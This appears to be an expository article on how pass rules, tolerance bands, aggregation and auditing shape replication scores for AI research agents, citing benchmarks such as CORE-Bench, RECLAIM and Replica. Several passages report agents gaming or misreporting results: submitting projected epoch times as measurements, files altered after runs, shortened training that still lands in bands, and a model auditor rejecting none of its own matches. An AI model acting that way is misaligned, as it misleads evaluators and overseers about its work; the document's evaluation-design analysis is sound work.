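Suppose a paper reports a three-point lead at 1 billion parameters, and an agent has only enough compute to train models with 35 million and 150 million. It adopts the prediction in step 4 and runs five seeds of each method at both sizes. The lead is 2.8 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.76 points, the 1.7-point drop has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so it is probably real. The lead is above the one-point minimum at both sizes, but it shrinks by more than half, so the prediction fails.

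Someone who had run only the smaller size would have reported a success. A fair verdict would be "With five seeds and the full test set, A leads at 35 and 150 million parameters, but the lead shrinks with size. The result is inconclusive at 1 billion." Any further money would be better spent on one larger size than on more seeds at these two.

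## Reaching a verdict from several numbers, runs and claims

A tolerance band applies to one number, but a target may consist of several numbers, an agent may make several attempts, and a paper usually makes several claims. The rule for combining them can change the verdict as much as the width of the band can.

### Several numbers in one target

Suppose a target consists of five accuracies, each with a 95% band. If the results are independent, the probability that a faithful run gets all five inside their bands is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A rule that requires all five to pass therefore rejects nearly a quarter of faithful runs, although each band alone rejects only one in twenty. With ten values, the rule rejects about 40%.

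The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate among the values. To fail at most 5% of faithful runs across five values, each value needs a 99% band, which fails only 1% of them. The correction works badly with few reference runs. For SharpZO, the 95% band from five reference runs extends 2.3 points either side of 79.2, but the 99% band extends 3.8 points, which is wide enough to include the baseline's 76.0. With 20 reference runs, the correction widens the band only from 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations either side of the mean.

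Another option is to keep the 95% bands and allow one miss. If the values are independent, about 98% of faithful runs then pass with five values and 91% with ten. The rule should limit the size of the miss and should not allow one on a value that the main claim depends on. Otherwise an agent could match four easy results, get the important one badly wrong, and still pass.

The values are often correlated. If one trained model is tested on five datasets, an unlucky training run can lower all five scores. The chance that a faithful run passes all five 95% bands rises from 77% when the scores are independent to about 82% when every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and to about 90% when the correlation is 0.9. The Bonferroni correction still keeps the chance of rejecting a faithful run below 5% in these cases, but its bands are wider than necessary.

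Several misses are also weaker evidence of a problem when the results are correlated. Five misses in separate experiments strongly suggest that something is wrong, but a single bad seed may explain five misses by one trained model. Wang and colleagues' 1,029 tasks come from only 387 experiments, so many share a run. One paper supplies 82 of them. If its results were independent and each had a 5% chance of missing, only 1.5% of faithful attempts would pass all 82. But three of four agents passed them all when given a repaired and documented version of the code, so that paper's results must either vary together or hardly vary at all.

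### Requiring every result or taking an average

CORE-Bench counts a paper as a success only if the agent answers every question about it correctly. Wang and colleagues report the share of individual tasks that an agent passes. The choice matters a great deal, as the results of one agent show. Claude Opus 5 worked from the released code of 36 papers, and its results in the first of three evaluations support all of these summaries:

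| Way of combining the results | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all 1,029 tasks passed | 89% |
| Share of tasks passed in each paper, averaged over papers | 88% |
| Papers with at least 80% of tasks passed | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Papers with every task passed | 14 of 36 (39%) |

Requiring every result to be reproduced makes sense when the results are useful only together, such as the two sides of a comparison, but it is harsh on papers that report many numbers. Under this rule, Opus 5 failed on a paper where it passed 80 of the 82 tasks and succeeded on another where it passed all three.

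An average has the opposite weakness, because easy results can make up for a missing central one. In one attempt on LiME, a method for training a single model on many tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 passed four of 19 tasks. It obtained the parameter counts, which are available before training finishes, but ran out of time before measuring any accuracy. It therefore scored 21% without producing any evidence of how well the method works.

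A pass rule can avoid both problems by requiring specific values to pass and including a count of how many others passed. If an average across papers is needed, averaging within each paper first keeps a paper with 82 tasks from having 27 times the weight of a paper with three.

### One attempt, the average and the best of several

An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same instructions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on 500 tasks that require fixing reported problems in real software. They tested three models in two scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools), each with two settings for choosing tokens. They ran every combination ten times, making 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten overall scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

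Making the models always choose the most likely token did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the text was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run went on to search a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second fixed the problem.

If an agent succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, two formulas estimate what would happen with k attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

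chance that all k succeed = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Suppose an agent reproduces a target in three of ten attempts. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 24 contain at least one success and three contain two. With two attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success is therefore 53%, and the chance that both succeed is 7%.

Bjarnason and colleagues averaged such estimates over all the tasks. The table gives the results for two of their combinations.

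| Measure | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate of one attempt | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 15.5% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because it almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

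An agent's average result over several attempts shows how likely it is to succeed when someone uses it once. A single attempt is a noisy estimate of the same thing. The best of several attempts shows whether the agent can reproduce the result at all. It also helps in judging the paper, because one faithful success shows that the result is obtainable even if four other attempts crashed.

But the best of several attempts is easy to misuse when success means landing in a tolerance band. An agent that shortens the SharpZO training would land within one point of the published score 49% of the time with one try and 97% of the time with five. Anyone who uses the best attempt should report all of them and check how the agent obtained the matching score.

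### Explaining a miss

A result outside the band has several possible explanations, and further checks can help to separate them.

| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Mistake in the attempt | The code or logs depart from the specification, and correcting this closes the gap |
| Run-to-run variation | Further seeds give results on both sides of the expected value, most of them inside the band |
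| Different hardware or software | The same code has a different average on the reference machine |
| Lucky published score | Faithful runs by several people average somewhat worse than the published score, with no sign of an error |
| Wrong published score | The authors' checkpoint, logs or code contradict the printed number |

Salunkhe and colleagues could not choose between these explanations for their 76 faithful attempts outside tolerance, but misses were more common when the agent had to train the model. There were 37 in 132 attempts with the authors' code but no released weights, and 24 in 136 with both. Run-to-run variation would produce more misses with training, but training also gives an agent more settings to get wrong. Variation between training runs can't explain the 24 misses with released weights, so many of them probably came from the test procedure, the software or the published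 score.

Only 15 misses were in the 132 attempts without released code. Many of those attempts failed earlier, for example because the agent ran the wrong experiment or never checked its version of the method, so the low count doesn't show greater accuracy. The count of 76 also depends on a language model, which classified each run as faithful or not from its transcript.

Human checks help narrow down why a result disagrees with its paper. In checks by Wang and colleagues, 183 of 1,463 results (12.5%) ran but disagreed with the paper. One person's mistake is an unlikely explanation, since five people measured each result. Chance accounts for some of the disagreements. If every published score were one more faithful run, about 5% of the 1,212 results that produced usable numbers would fall outside their 95% bands. That is about 61 results, or a third of the 183, and probably fewer because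 the bands have a minimum width.

Conflicts between papers and their code may explain many of the rest. Wang and colleagues used agents to compare the two. The agents recorded 238 contradictions affecting 669 results, though no person has confirmed them. In one case, the learning rate was 0.0001 in the paper and 0.001 in the code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues found similar problems in a random sample of 100 papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their system reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial findings are included. A discrepancy need not change the result, so these counts do not measure how many published numbers are wrong.

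Wang and colleagues' main experiment gives evidence that many misses come from the attempt. An agent first repaired each paper's code and packaged it with installation scripts, commands for each experiment and a guide. Four other agents then tried the same tasks with either the original code or the package. With the package, 813 failures became successes, including 348 where the earlier number had been outside the band. The targets and bands were the same, so most of those earlier misses can't have come from the paper. Some would have disappeared on a second try anyway, and 84 results went from a success to a number outside the band.

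Some of the repaired mistakes were simple. For one task, Sonnet 5 had to combine four measurements into a single score, but neither the paper nor the code explained how. It added them and reported 60. The guide specified the mean, and the later attempt reported 15.

An agent can also miss a target because it follows the rules. In one experiment, one of many repetitions of a random sampling procedure got stuck and gave an undefined value, which made the average undefined and left three measurements missing. Opus 5 declined to replace only the failed repetition, because that would have meant choosing which runs to keep after seeing their results.

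### When the published score was lucky

Suppose a team tries ten variants of SharpZO that are in fact equally good, each with an expected accuracy of 79.2 and a standard deviation of 0.76. It runs each variant once and publishes the best. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about

79.2 + 1.54 × 0.76 ≈ 80.4

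A new run of the team's chosen variant still has an expected accuracy of 79.2 and only a one in eleven chance of beating the published score, though the team may honestly believe that it has found the best variant. The five invented reference runs, which range from 78.2 to 80.1, would all fall below the published score.

Only about 40% of faithful runs would fall within one point of 80.4, compared with 79% when the published score was 79.42. The 95% prediction interval from the reference runs doesn't depend on the published score, but it extends to 81.5, so the published 80.4 would also count as compatible.

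If the team runs an equally good baseline only once, its own method will appear about 1.2 points better, and most of that difference will probably disappear when someone reruns both methods with several seeds.

A lucky score is hard to recognize from one paper, because many mistakes in a reproduction attempt also make the result worse. It helps to ask the authors how many variants and seeds they tried. In a large collection of faithful attempts, if papers reported their best scores, the reproduced results should be worse than the published ones more often than better.

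An agent may fail on a RECLAIM target because the original authors got a lucky result, whereas Wang and colleagues use human runs to remove the most extreme of these cases from their benchmark.

### Checking a match

A number inside the band counts only if it came from the specified experiment. When the target was the time for an epoch (one full pass through the training data), one agent submitted projected times to Wang and colleagues, such as 206 seconds instead of a measured 32.5. The band did not exclude these projections.

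The agent had timed part of the data and scaled the results up to a full epoch of 2,502 steps. Such a projection may be accurate, but it assumes that the remaining steps take as long as the timed ones, and presenting it as a measurement hides that assumption. The submitted files had also changed 8 to 17 minutes after the programs ended, and they no longer matched the output captured during the runs.

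Wang and colleagues reject a match if an agent copied the number, measured something else, altered an input to the calculation, chose which result to report after seeing the values, or calculated the wrong statistic. One auditing agent must cite specific evidence that the violation affected the number, and a second agent tries to refute it.

Automated auditing removes a noticeable share of matches. In the first evaluation with the original code, an auditor based on OpenAI's Codex rejected 330 of 3,473 matches (9.5%), and Claude rejected 164 of the same matches (4.7%). Two people then reviewed 818 outcomes from eight papers and found 39 invalid. Codex had caught 31 of these and Claude 24, and each had wrongly rejected four valid results. A match that passes an automated audit is therefore much more trustworthy than an unchecked one, but some invalid matches still get through.

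### From claims to a whole paper

SAI's July 2026 audit of ICML papers scored each paper by the share of its claims that agents could reproduce. The score exceeded 40% for 34 papers and 80% for eight. Press accounts differ on how many papers these were drawn from. According to 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, 92 papers had at least five checkable claims and 58 of them could not be reproduced. Huxiu reports 105 completed reproductions, though it also reports that only 104 papers had released code.

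The total is more likely to be 92 than 105, because subtracting the 34 papers above the 40% threshold from 92 leaves exactly 58. The shares are then 37% and 9%, rather than 32% and 8%. The count of 58 depends on the threshold and includes papers with a third of their claims reproduced, so it does not mean that 58 papers were shown to be wrong.

A percentage threshold is also stricter for some papers than for others. When each claim either passes or fails, a paper with five claims has to pass all five to exceed 80%, while a paper with ten can fail one. If every claim is sound and has an independent 90% chance of passing, the paper with five claims will exceed the threshold 59% of the time, and the paper with ten 74% of the time.

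Untested claims had a large effect on SAI's scores. The median score was 28% to 30%, depending on the minimum number of claims required to include a paper. Excluding experiments that had not run, had stopped early or had needed too much hardware raised it to 42% to 50%. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can now repeat those experiments exactly. Counting untested claims as failures makes sense for measuring how much of the literature outsiders can check, but not for measuring how much of it is correct.

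The claims also differ in importance. One of the papers presented training only 0.77% of a model's parameters as a main advantage of its method. In the released checkpoint, 6.31% of the parameters had been trained, about eight times as many. Even if all the paper's other claims held, a score of 80% or 90% would hide the failure of a central one.

Other summaries of a paper depend just as much on the rule. Participants in the public ICML challenge that Abid describes examined 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. At least one claim was confirmed in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12%, a gap that the number of claims per paper helps to explain. Iversen and colleagues' system found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers in their sample.

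Assessors should therefore name a paper's central claims before starting any runs, and the verdict should give the outcome of each. It can summarize the other claims as counts, with untested ones listed separately. "The central claim was reproduced; of four others, two were reproduced, one was contradicted and one was not tested" is more useful than "60% reproduced". The following verdicts can be used for single targets and for claims.

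| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | A faithful run meets the pass rule, and its records support the number | TAMI's five runs of 98.88 to 98.92, against a published 98.89 |
| Partly reproduced | Some required results pass and others fail; the verdict names both | LayerNorm Scaling, where the perplexity was close but most of the improvement was missing |
| Not reproduced in this attempt | A run misses the pass rule, and the cause is unknown | RECLAIM's 76 faithful attempts outside tolerance |
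| Invalid attempt | The number came from a different experiment or lacks supporting records, even if it matches | The projected epoch times |
| Contradicted | Independent faithful runs consistently rule out the result, or the authors' own materials disprove it | The claim of training 0.77% of the parameters |
| Inconclusive | The experiment ran, but it could not distinguish success from failure | Sahu and Pandey's filter experiment, where the band accepts every possible result |
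| Not tested | Missing files, lack of access or cost prevented the experiment | Experiments that need a withdrawn model |

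## What a replication score says about research capability

A benchmark combines the verdicts on many attempts into one replication score. That score depends on the pass rule as well as the agent, so a looser rule raises it even if the agent does nothing differently.

### The score as a mixture

Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the specified experiment faithfully. Let a be the share of those faithful attempts that pass, and b the share of all other attempts that pass anyway. Then

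score = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Only p describes how often the agent did the right experiment. The pass rule has a large influence on both a and b, and b also depends on how big the agent's mistakes are. Suppose an agent is faithful in 60% of its attempts:

| Rule | a | b | Score | Share of passes that are faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.95 | 0.30 | 69% | 83% |
| Strict | 0.80 | 0.10 | 52% | 92% |

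Of the 100 attempts, 60 are faithful replications. The loose rule rejects three of these and accepts 12 unfaithful ones, giving a score of 69%. The strict rule rejects 12 faithful attempts and accepts four unfaithful ones, giving a score of 52%. The scores differ by 17 points even though the work is identical.

The choice of rule can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose one agent is faithful in 60% of attempts and crashes in the rest, so its b is zero. Another is faithful in 50%, but its remaining attempts contain small mistakes and pass at the rates in the table. The second agent leads 62.5% to 57% under the loose rule, but the first leads 48% to 45% under the strict rule.

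A perfect agent has p = 1, so its score is a. If the rule is a 95% prediction interval with no minimum width, the agent will score about 95% on average, and if it is an 80% interval, about 80%. A rule that requires a result within 5% of SharpZO's lead over the invented baseline would pass only about 12% of faithful single-run comparisons, so a perfect agent would seem to fail most of the time. Lucky published scores also reduce the score a perfect agent can expect.

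Benchmark designers can estimate both rates before they test any agent. They can estimate a by grading trusted runs as if an agent had submitted them. They can also grade runs with deliberate mistakes, such as shortened training, to see how often that kind of mistake would pass.

Checking how the agent got its number lowers b without narrowing the band. If an audit caught four in five of the unfaithful passes and wrongly rejected almost no others, the loose rule's score would fall from 69% to about 59%, and nearly all of the remaining passes would be faithful attempts. Real audits are less thorough. For example, the violations Wang and colleagues check for don't include honest mistakes such as a wrong learning rate.

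### Changing only the width of the band

Wang and colleagues regraded one complete evaluation with 80% intervals instead of 95% intervals, keeping the tasks and the auditor's judgments the same. The agents had worked from either the authors' released code or the repaired and documented package.

| Agent | Released code, 95% band | Released code, 80% band | Repaired package, 95% band | Repaired package, 80% band |
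|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 82.0% | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 63.9% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 61.3% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 47.7% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

With released code, the stricter rule lowered Opus 5's score by about 7 points and Gemini's by 20. With the repaired package, it lowered no agent's score by more than 4 points.

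If every pass came from a faithful run and results followed a bell curve, about 16% of the passes would lie inside the 95% band but outside the 80% one. For Gemini with released code, the figure was 29%. Many of its passes therefore probably came from runs with a systematic shift small enough to stay inside the 95% band. Since many tasks share a run, a few faulty experiments could account for much of the excess.

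With the package, only 3% to 4% of passes lay in that outer zone, compared with the expected 16%. Opus 5's 92.3% would also be hard to explain if only 80% of faithful runs could pass. The bands must therefore be more generous than their names suggest, partly because they have a minimum width of 1% and partly because the reference runs include differences between five people's setups, whereas the package gives every agent the same setup. The agents could also see the published scores, which may have influenced some of their choices.

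The four agents ranked in the same order, but the gap between the best and the worst with released code grew from 22 to 34 points. The package's benefit to Gemini grew from 23 to 39 points.

The audit moved Gemini from second place to last. Before it, 84.5% of Gemini's results with released code were inside the 95% band, but the main auditor, Codex, rejected 173 of those 869 matches. Gemini also ranked last when Claude Opus 5 did the auditing. Opus 5 rejected none of its own 961 matches, while Codex rejected 43 of them. This may be leniency towards its own work or just a less thorough audit, but it is a good reason to use an auditor from a different developer.

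Sometimes the tolerance matters much less. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) regraded 96 attempts and found that 92% kept the same verdict when the tolerance was doubled, and 88% did when it was halved. But the changed verdicts can be concentrated in a single task. On one task, all three of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts passed at the original tolerance and failed at half of it.

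A replication score can depend more on the grade a whole paper needs to count as reproduced than on the tolerance for each number. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent reproduced calculations from computational physics papers. It came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 claims, and within 10% for 83.2%. Only 6 of 111 papers (about 5%) got the top grade, "exact", but 90.9% of the 110 papers that could be scored were at least "qualitatively correct".

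### Full and partial reproductions in RECLAIM

Salunkhe and colleagues count a grade of 8 or more out of 10 as a reproduction and a grade of 6 or 7 as a partial result. On papers that required training a model, their strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fully reproduced 27% (9 of 33) but reached at least a partial result on 67% (22 of 33).

The partial grades also separate the agents better. On these papers, the four agents' rates of full reproduction ranged only from 15% to 27%, while their rates of partial results or better ranged from 27% to 70%.

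The results also depend on what the authors released:

| What the authors released | Best agent's full reproductions |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The drop from 41% to 27% could be due to chance, because each agent tried each paper only once. The fixed 5% tolerance may also explain part of the drop, because retraining adds run-to-run variation.

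The mixture formula gives a rough idea of how much the tolerance matters. Adding the 76 faithful attempts outside tolerance to the 73 reproductions gives 149 apparently faithful attempts out of 400, so p is about 37% and a is about 49%. If those estimates were right, even a perfect agent would score only about 49%. The ceiling is probably higher than that, because some of the 76 attempts may contain unnoticed mistakes.

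Some of the failures do provide evidence about research skill. In 63 attempts, the agent rebuilt a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The two stronger agents made this mistake less often than the two weaker ones. Computing time was not the main obstacle, since failed attempts used on average only 29% of their budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used 6% of the available time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these results don't show what the best agents can do.

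### Reporting rules that change the score

A score also depends on which attempts count and how the benchmark combines them. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) rescored stored outputs from several agent benchmarks under different published rules, without rerunning any agents.

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench, past machine learning competitions | Passing means beating the median entry, or winning a gold medal | 34.2% or 13.3% |
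| τ-bench, customer service with software tools | The grader checks the final database, or the agent's tool calls | Scores change by up to 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Missing answers count as failures, or drop out of the total | The gap between two agents is 15.6 or 13.3 points |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | Different software runs the tests | Scores change by 0.6 points |

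The same choices arise in reproduction, although none of these is a reproduction benchmark and the models are old. If an agent reproduces 45 of 100 targets and crashes on another 10, its score is 45% if crashes count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. Counting them as failures is right if the agent caused them, and excluding them makes sense if the benchmark's servers failed.

Readers usually can't tell which scoring rule applied. Masters and colleagues examined 50 widely used code repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. They propose publishing the full record of every attempt, the scoring rule, and a list of what the rule excludes, which would let anyone recompute the score under a different rule.

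### How CORE-Bench saturated

When its creators built CORE-Bench, which tests agents on running released code, the best agent solved about 20% of the tasks. At the hardest level, the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows 51% for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported three very different scores for a single model:

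| How Claude Opus 4.5 was run and graded | Score |
|---|---|
| In the benchmark's own scaffold | 42% |
| In Claude Code, with automatic grading | 78% |
| In Claude Code, after people corrected the grading | 95% |

A better scaffold added 36 points, and correcting the grading added another 17. The grading faults were hard to notice earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

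Nadgir and colleagues then searched the agents' logs for further faults. For each task, they compared the original grade with separate judgments of whether the agent had properly reproduced the paper and properly worked out the final answer. If it had done both and still failed, the fault lay in the question, the answer key or the grading. If it had passed by guessing the answer or reading it from an existing file, the task had a shortcut. Most of the remaining failures were the agent's own mistakes.

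| Fault in the benchmark | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| The grading rejected valid answers | 7 |
| The task was impossible, for example because data had disappeared | 4 |
| The question was unclear or wrong | 3 |
| The answer key was wrong | 1 |
| The agent could get the answer through a shortcut | 20 |

Of the 45 tasks, 31 had an error or a shortcut, and four of those had both. The errors lowered scores and the shortcuts raised them. For example, one question required the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colors.

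Version 1.1 removed 16 of these tasks, corrected 15 and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent solved all of them, and the next four each missed one. The benchmark was therefore still saturated after the repairs, and shortcuts alone did not explain the high scores.

Nadgir and colleagues also classified the 56 failures in 390 attempts on the new version. Only three involved rounding or the format of the answer. In 18 the agent computed the wrong thing, and in 14 it ran out of time while repeatedly trying to fix errors. The scaffold still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex program but only 51% in the benchmark's original scaffold, so each score measures the model and scaffold together.

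CORE-Bench's results are compatible with RECLAIM's much lower ones. CORE-Bench includes only papers with code that its creators had managed to run and that finished in under 45 minutes, and the models tested on it were newer and stronger. Its results show that the best agents can reliably get working code to run and read the output, but they are little evidence of whether those agents can rebuild a method from its description.

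### What each kind of rule rewards

| Kind of rule | What it mainly rewards | How an agent can pass without that skill |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | Careful execution and recovering unstated details | A mistake too small for the band, or a lucky seed |
| Trends and comparisons | Understanding the claim and testing it fairly | A weak baseline, or a trend so vague that almost any result fits |
| Reduced scale | Designing an experiment and judging what can be cut | An experiment too small to test the claim, with a lenient grader |

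Much of the work in matching a paper's number is finding settings that the paper does not state clearly. When Opus 5 tried to reproduce HELIX, a method for filling gaps in time series, it restored the paper's model design but kept the batch size and learning rate from the released code. Its error was 0.153, well above the accepted range of 0.125 to 0.134. The repaired package used both settings from an older version of the code that matched the paper's design, and the next attempt had an error of 0.130.

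Wang and colleagues reviewed 813 cases in which agents failed with the released code but succeeded with the package. About 35% of these successes came from clearer settings, measurement rules or links between experiments and results. About 33% came from repairs to the software, code or files, and 27% from replacing an invalid shortcut with a proper measurement. Across three evaluations, the gap between the best and worst agents shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 points with the package. Most of the difference between these agents therefore came from how well they filled gaps in the released material and avoided shortcuts, rather than from whether they could run a well-documented experiment.

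To reproduce a comparison, an agent has to work out which difference the paper's argument depends on and test both methods fairly. It also has to notice when the comparison is meaningless, such as when a faulty switch leaves a component on in both runs. These skills are closer to interpreting research than matching a number is, but if the scoring rule checks only the direction of an effect, an agent without them can pass half the time by luck.

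In a reduced-scale replication, the agent decides what to shrink, what to keep and which result would count against the claim. Researchers make similar decisions when they plan a new study. The grader has to judge the design as well as the result, so the score depends more on the grader's judgment.

A percentage score avoids a pass mark but still needs a sensible zero point. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, scores the agent's tool as a percentage of the released tool's score. On that scale, the invented baseline for SharpZO would get 96%, because 76.0 is 96% of 79.42. It would get zero if the score measured how much of the lead over the baseline the agent recovered.

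### Strict or loose rules as evidence of ability

The main argument for strict rules is that they are hard to satisfy without doing the work. A narrow band around a reliable reference value leaves little room for a different method to pass, and the grader needs little judgment to apply it. Precision also matters in research itself, because many new methods improve on old ones by a point or less, and an agent whose setup is off by two points could easily mistake an error for a discovery.

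Strict rules also penalize agents for things that have little to do with research ability. An agent can fail because of an unlucky seed, a different GPU or a setting the paper omits. A scientist who rebuilt the method, found the same effect and explained the remaining gap would fail under these rules despite having done good research.

Loose rules come closer to testing what most researchers want to know, which is whether the method works. In *Scientist World* (2026), a system in which agents turn papers into reusable research environments, the agents need not match the exact numbers, but they must implement each paper's actual method and show that it works as claimed. Under the system's instructions, fitting a substitute to the published data counts as fabrication.

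Reproducing an exact figure is better evidence of reliable execution, while a well-designed comparison or reduced-scale study is better evidence of scientific judgment. The exact figure is better evidence only if the tolerance band allows for normal variation and someone checks how the agent got its number. Using both kinds of evidence is better than looking for one tolerance that measures everything.

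Even a high score on both would leave much of research unmeasured. In a reproduction, the original authors have already chosen the question, found a method that works and shown what the answer should look like. No submission met all the conditions for success on the unsolved problems that Lee and colleagues set.

### How the rule affects trends over time

A looser rule requires a smaller share of faithful attempts to reach any given score. With the values of a and b from the first table, the loose score reaches 75% when 69% of attempts are faithful, while the strict score needs 93%. The loose score also starts higher and grows by a smaller proportion as the faithful share rises. If that share doubles from 20% to 40%, the loose score rises from 43% to 56%, and the strict score from 24% to 38%.

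A loose rule can also stop measuring progress while agents are still improving. The 5% rule passes almost every SharpZO run, even when the agent shortens the training, so an agent that learned to train for the full length could hardly raise its score. If runs had to be within one point of the published score, the same improvement would raise the agent's score considerably.

An overly strict rule for counting a result as reproduced can hide progress. If agents move from crashing to running nearly correct experiments, a score that counts only full reproductions may hardly change while the share of partial results rises quickly. A chart of both would show the improvement.

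Corrections to a benchmark can look like progress too. Opus 4.5's rise from 78% to 95% on CORE-Bench came entirely from regrading, and the leaderboard lists the 95% beside older scores that nobody had corrected in the same way. When a grading rule changes, the benchmark's maintainers should regrade stored answers from earlier agents. If those answers no longer exist, they should plot the old and new scores as separate lines.

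### Pass rules as training rewards

A pass rule has more influence when developers use it to train an agent, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. An agent can raise its score by doing more experiments faithfully, which raises p, or by getting better at passing experiments it didn't do faithfully, which raises b. If the reward depends only on landing near a visible number, the agent can easily earn it by repeating runs until one matches.

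Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, designed a reward that covers more than how well the reproduced figure matches the original. Their task collection, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 papers. The agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out, and has one hour and one-seventh of a GPU to produce the missing figure from its own experiments. If the full experiment doesn't fit within those limits, it is instructed to run the most faithful smaller version.

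A language model writes a separate scoring guide for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the guide concentrates on the paper's claim and not on details such as the range of the axes. A coding agent then inspects the work, including the code and the log, and compares the result with the original. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five things:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
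- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat

The reward is the average of the five scores, so a perfect-looking figure alone earns only 0.2. But an agent that did well on everything else and got zero for integrity could still earn 0.8. RECLAIM reduces the whole grade to zero for a serious violation, such as copying a number from the paper. A training reward would be safer with a similar rule.

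Falck and colleagues used Replica to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that gives coding work to the much larger GPT-5.5. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks from machine learning papers like those it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from papers applying AI to other sciences, which it had not trained on. On those new tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

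Faraday reached the pass mark on a larger share of tasks than the other agents did, wherever that mark was set for the familiar kind of task and almost wherever it was set for the new kind, so its lead depends little on the choice of pass mark. The lead may still depend on the judge, because Faraday had trained on rewards from the same kind of judge that graded the final comparison. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had put it ahead. That supports the judge's verdict in those cases, but doesn't test whether the judge had missed good work by the other agents.

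Hiding the figure removes the agent's easiest way to aim for the right answer. The agent may still have seen the figure, because the papers are well known and it has internet access.

### What to report with a score

A replication score is much easier to interpret if the report also gives:

- the pass rule, who set it and whether they did so before the runs
- the estimated pass rates of trusted runs and of runs with known mistakes
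- the score under at least one stricter and one looser rule
- separate counts of faithful passes, faithful misses, rejected matches and attempts without a result
- who checked the matches, and how often that check is wrong
- what the agent received, including code, weights, published scores, time and computing power
- the model, the scaffold and their versions
- the number of attempts per target, and whether the score is an average or the best of several
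- the number of papers as well as the number of results, since results from one paper often succeed or fail together
- the version of the benchmark, and whether earlier agents' scores use the same grading

The full records should be available so that others can apply a different rule.

The main result can still be short. For Opus 5, it could read: "In one evaluation with released code, Opus 5 in Claude Code reproduced 918 of 1,029 results from 36 papers (89.2%) using 95% bands, or 82.0% using 80% bands. Another 43 results were inside the 95% bands, but the Codex auditor rejected them. The remaining 68 were outside those bands or missing."
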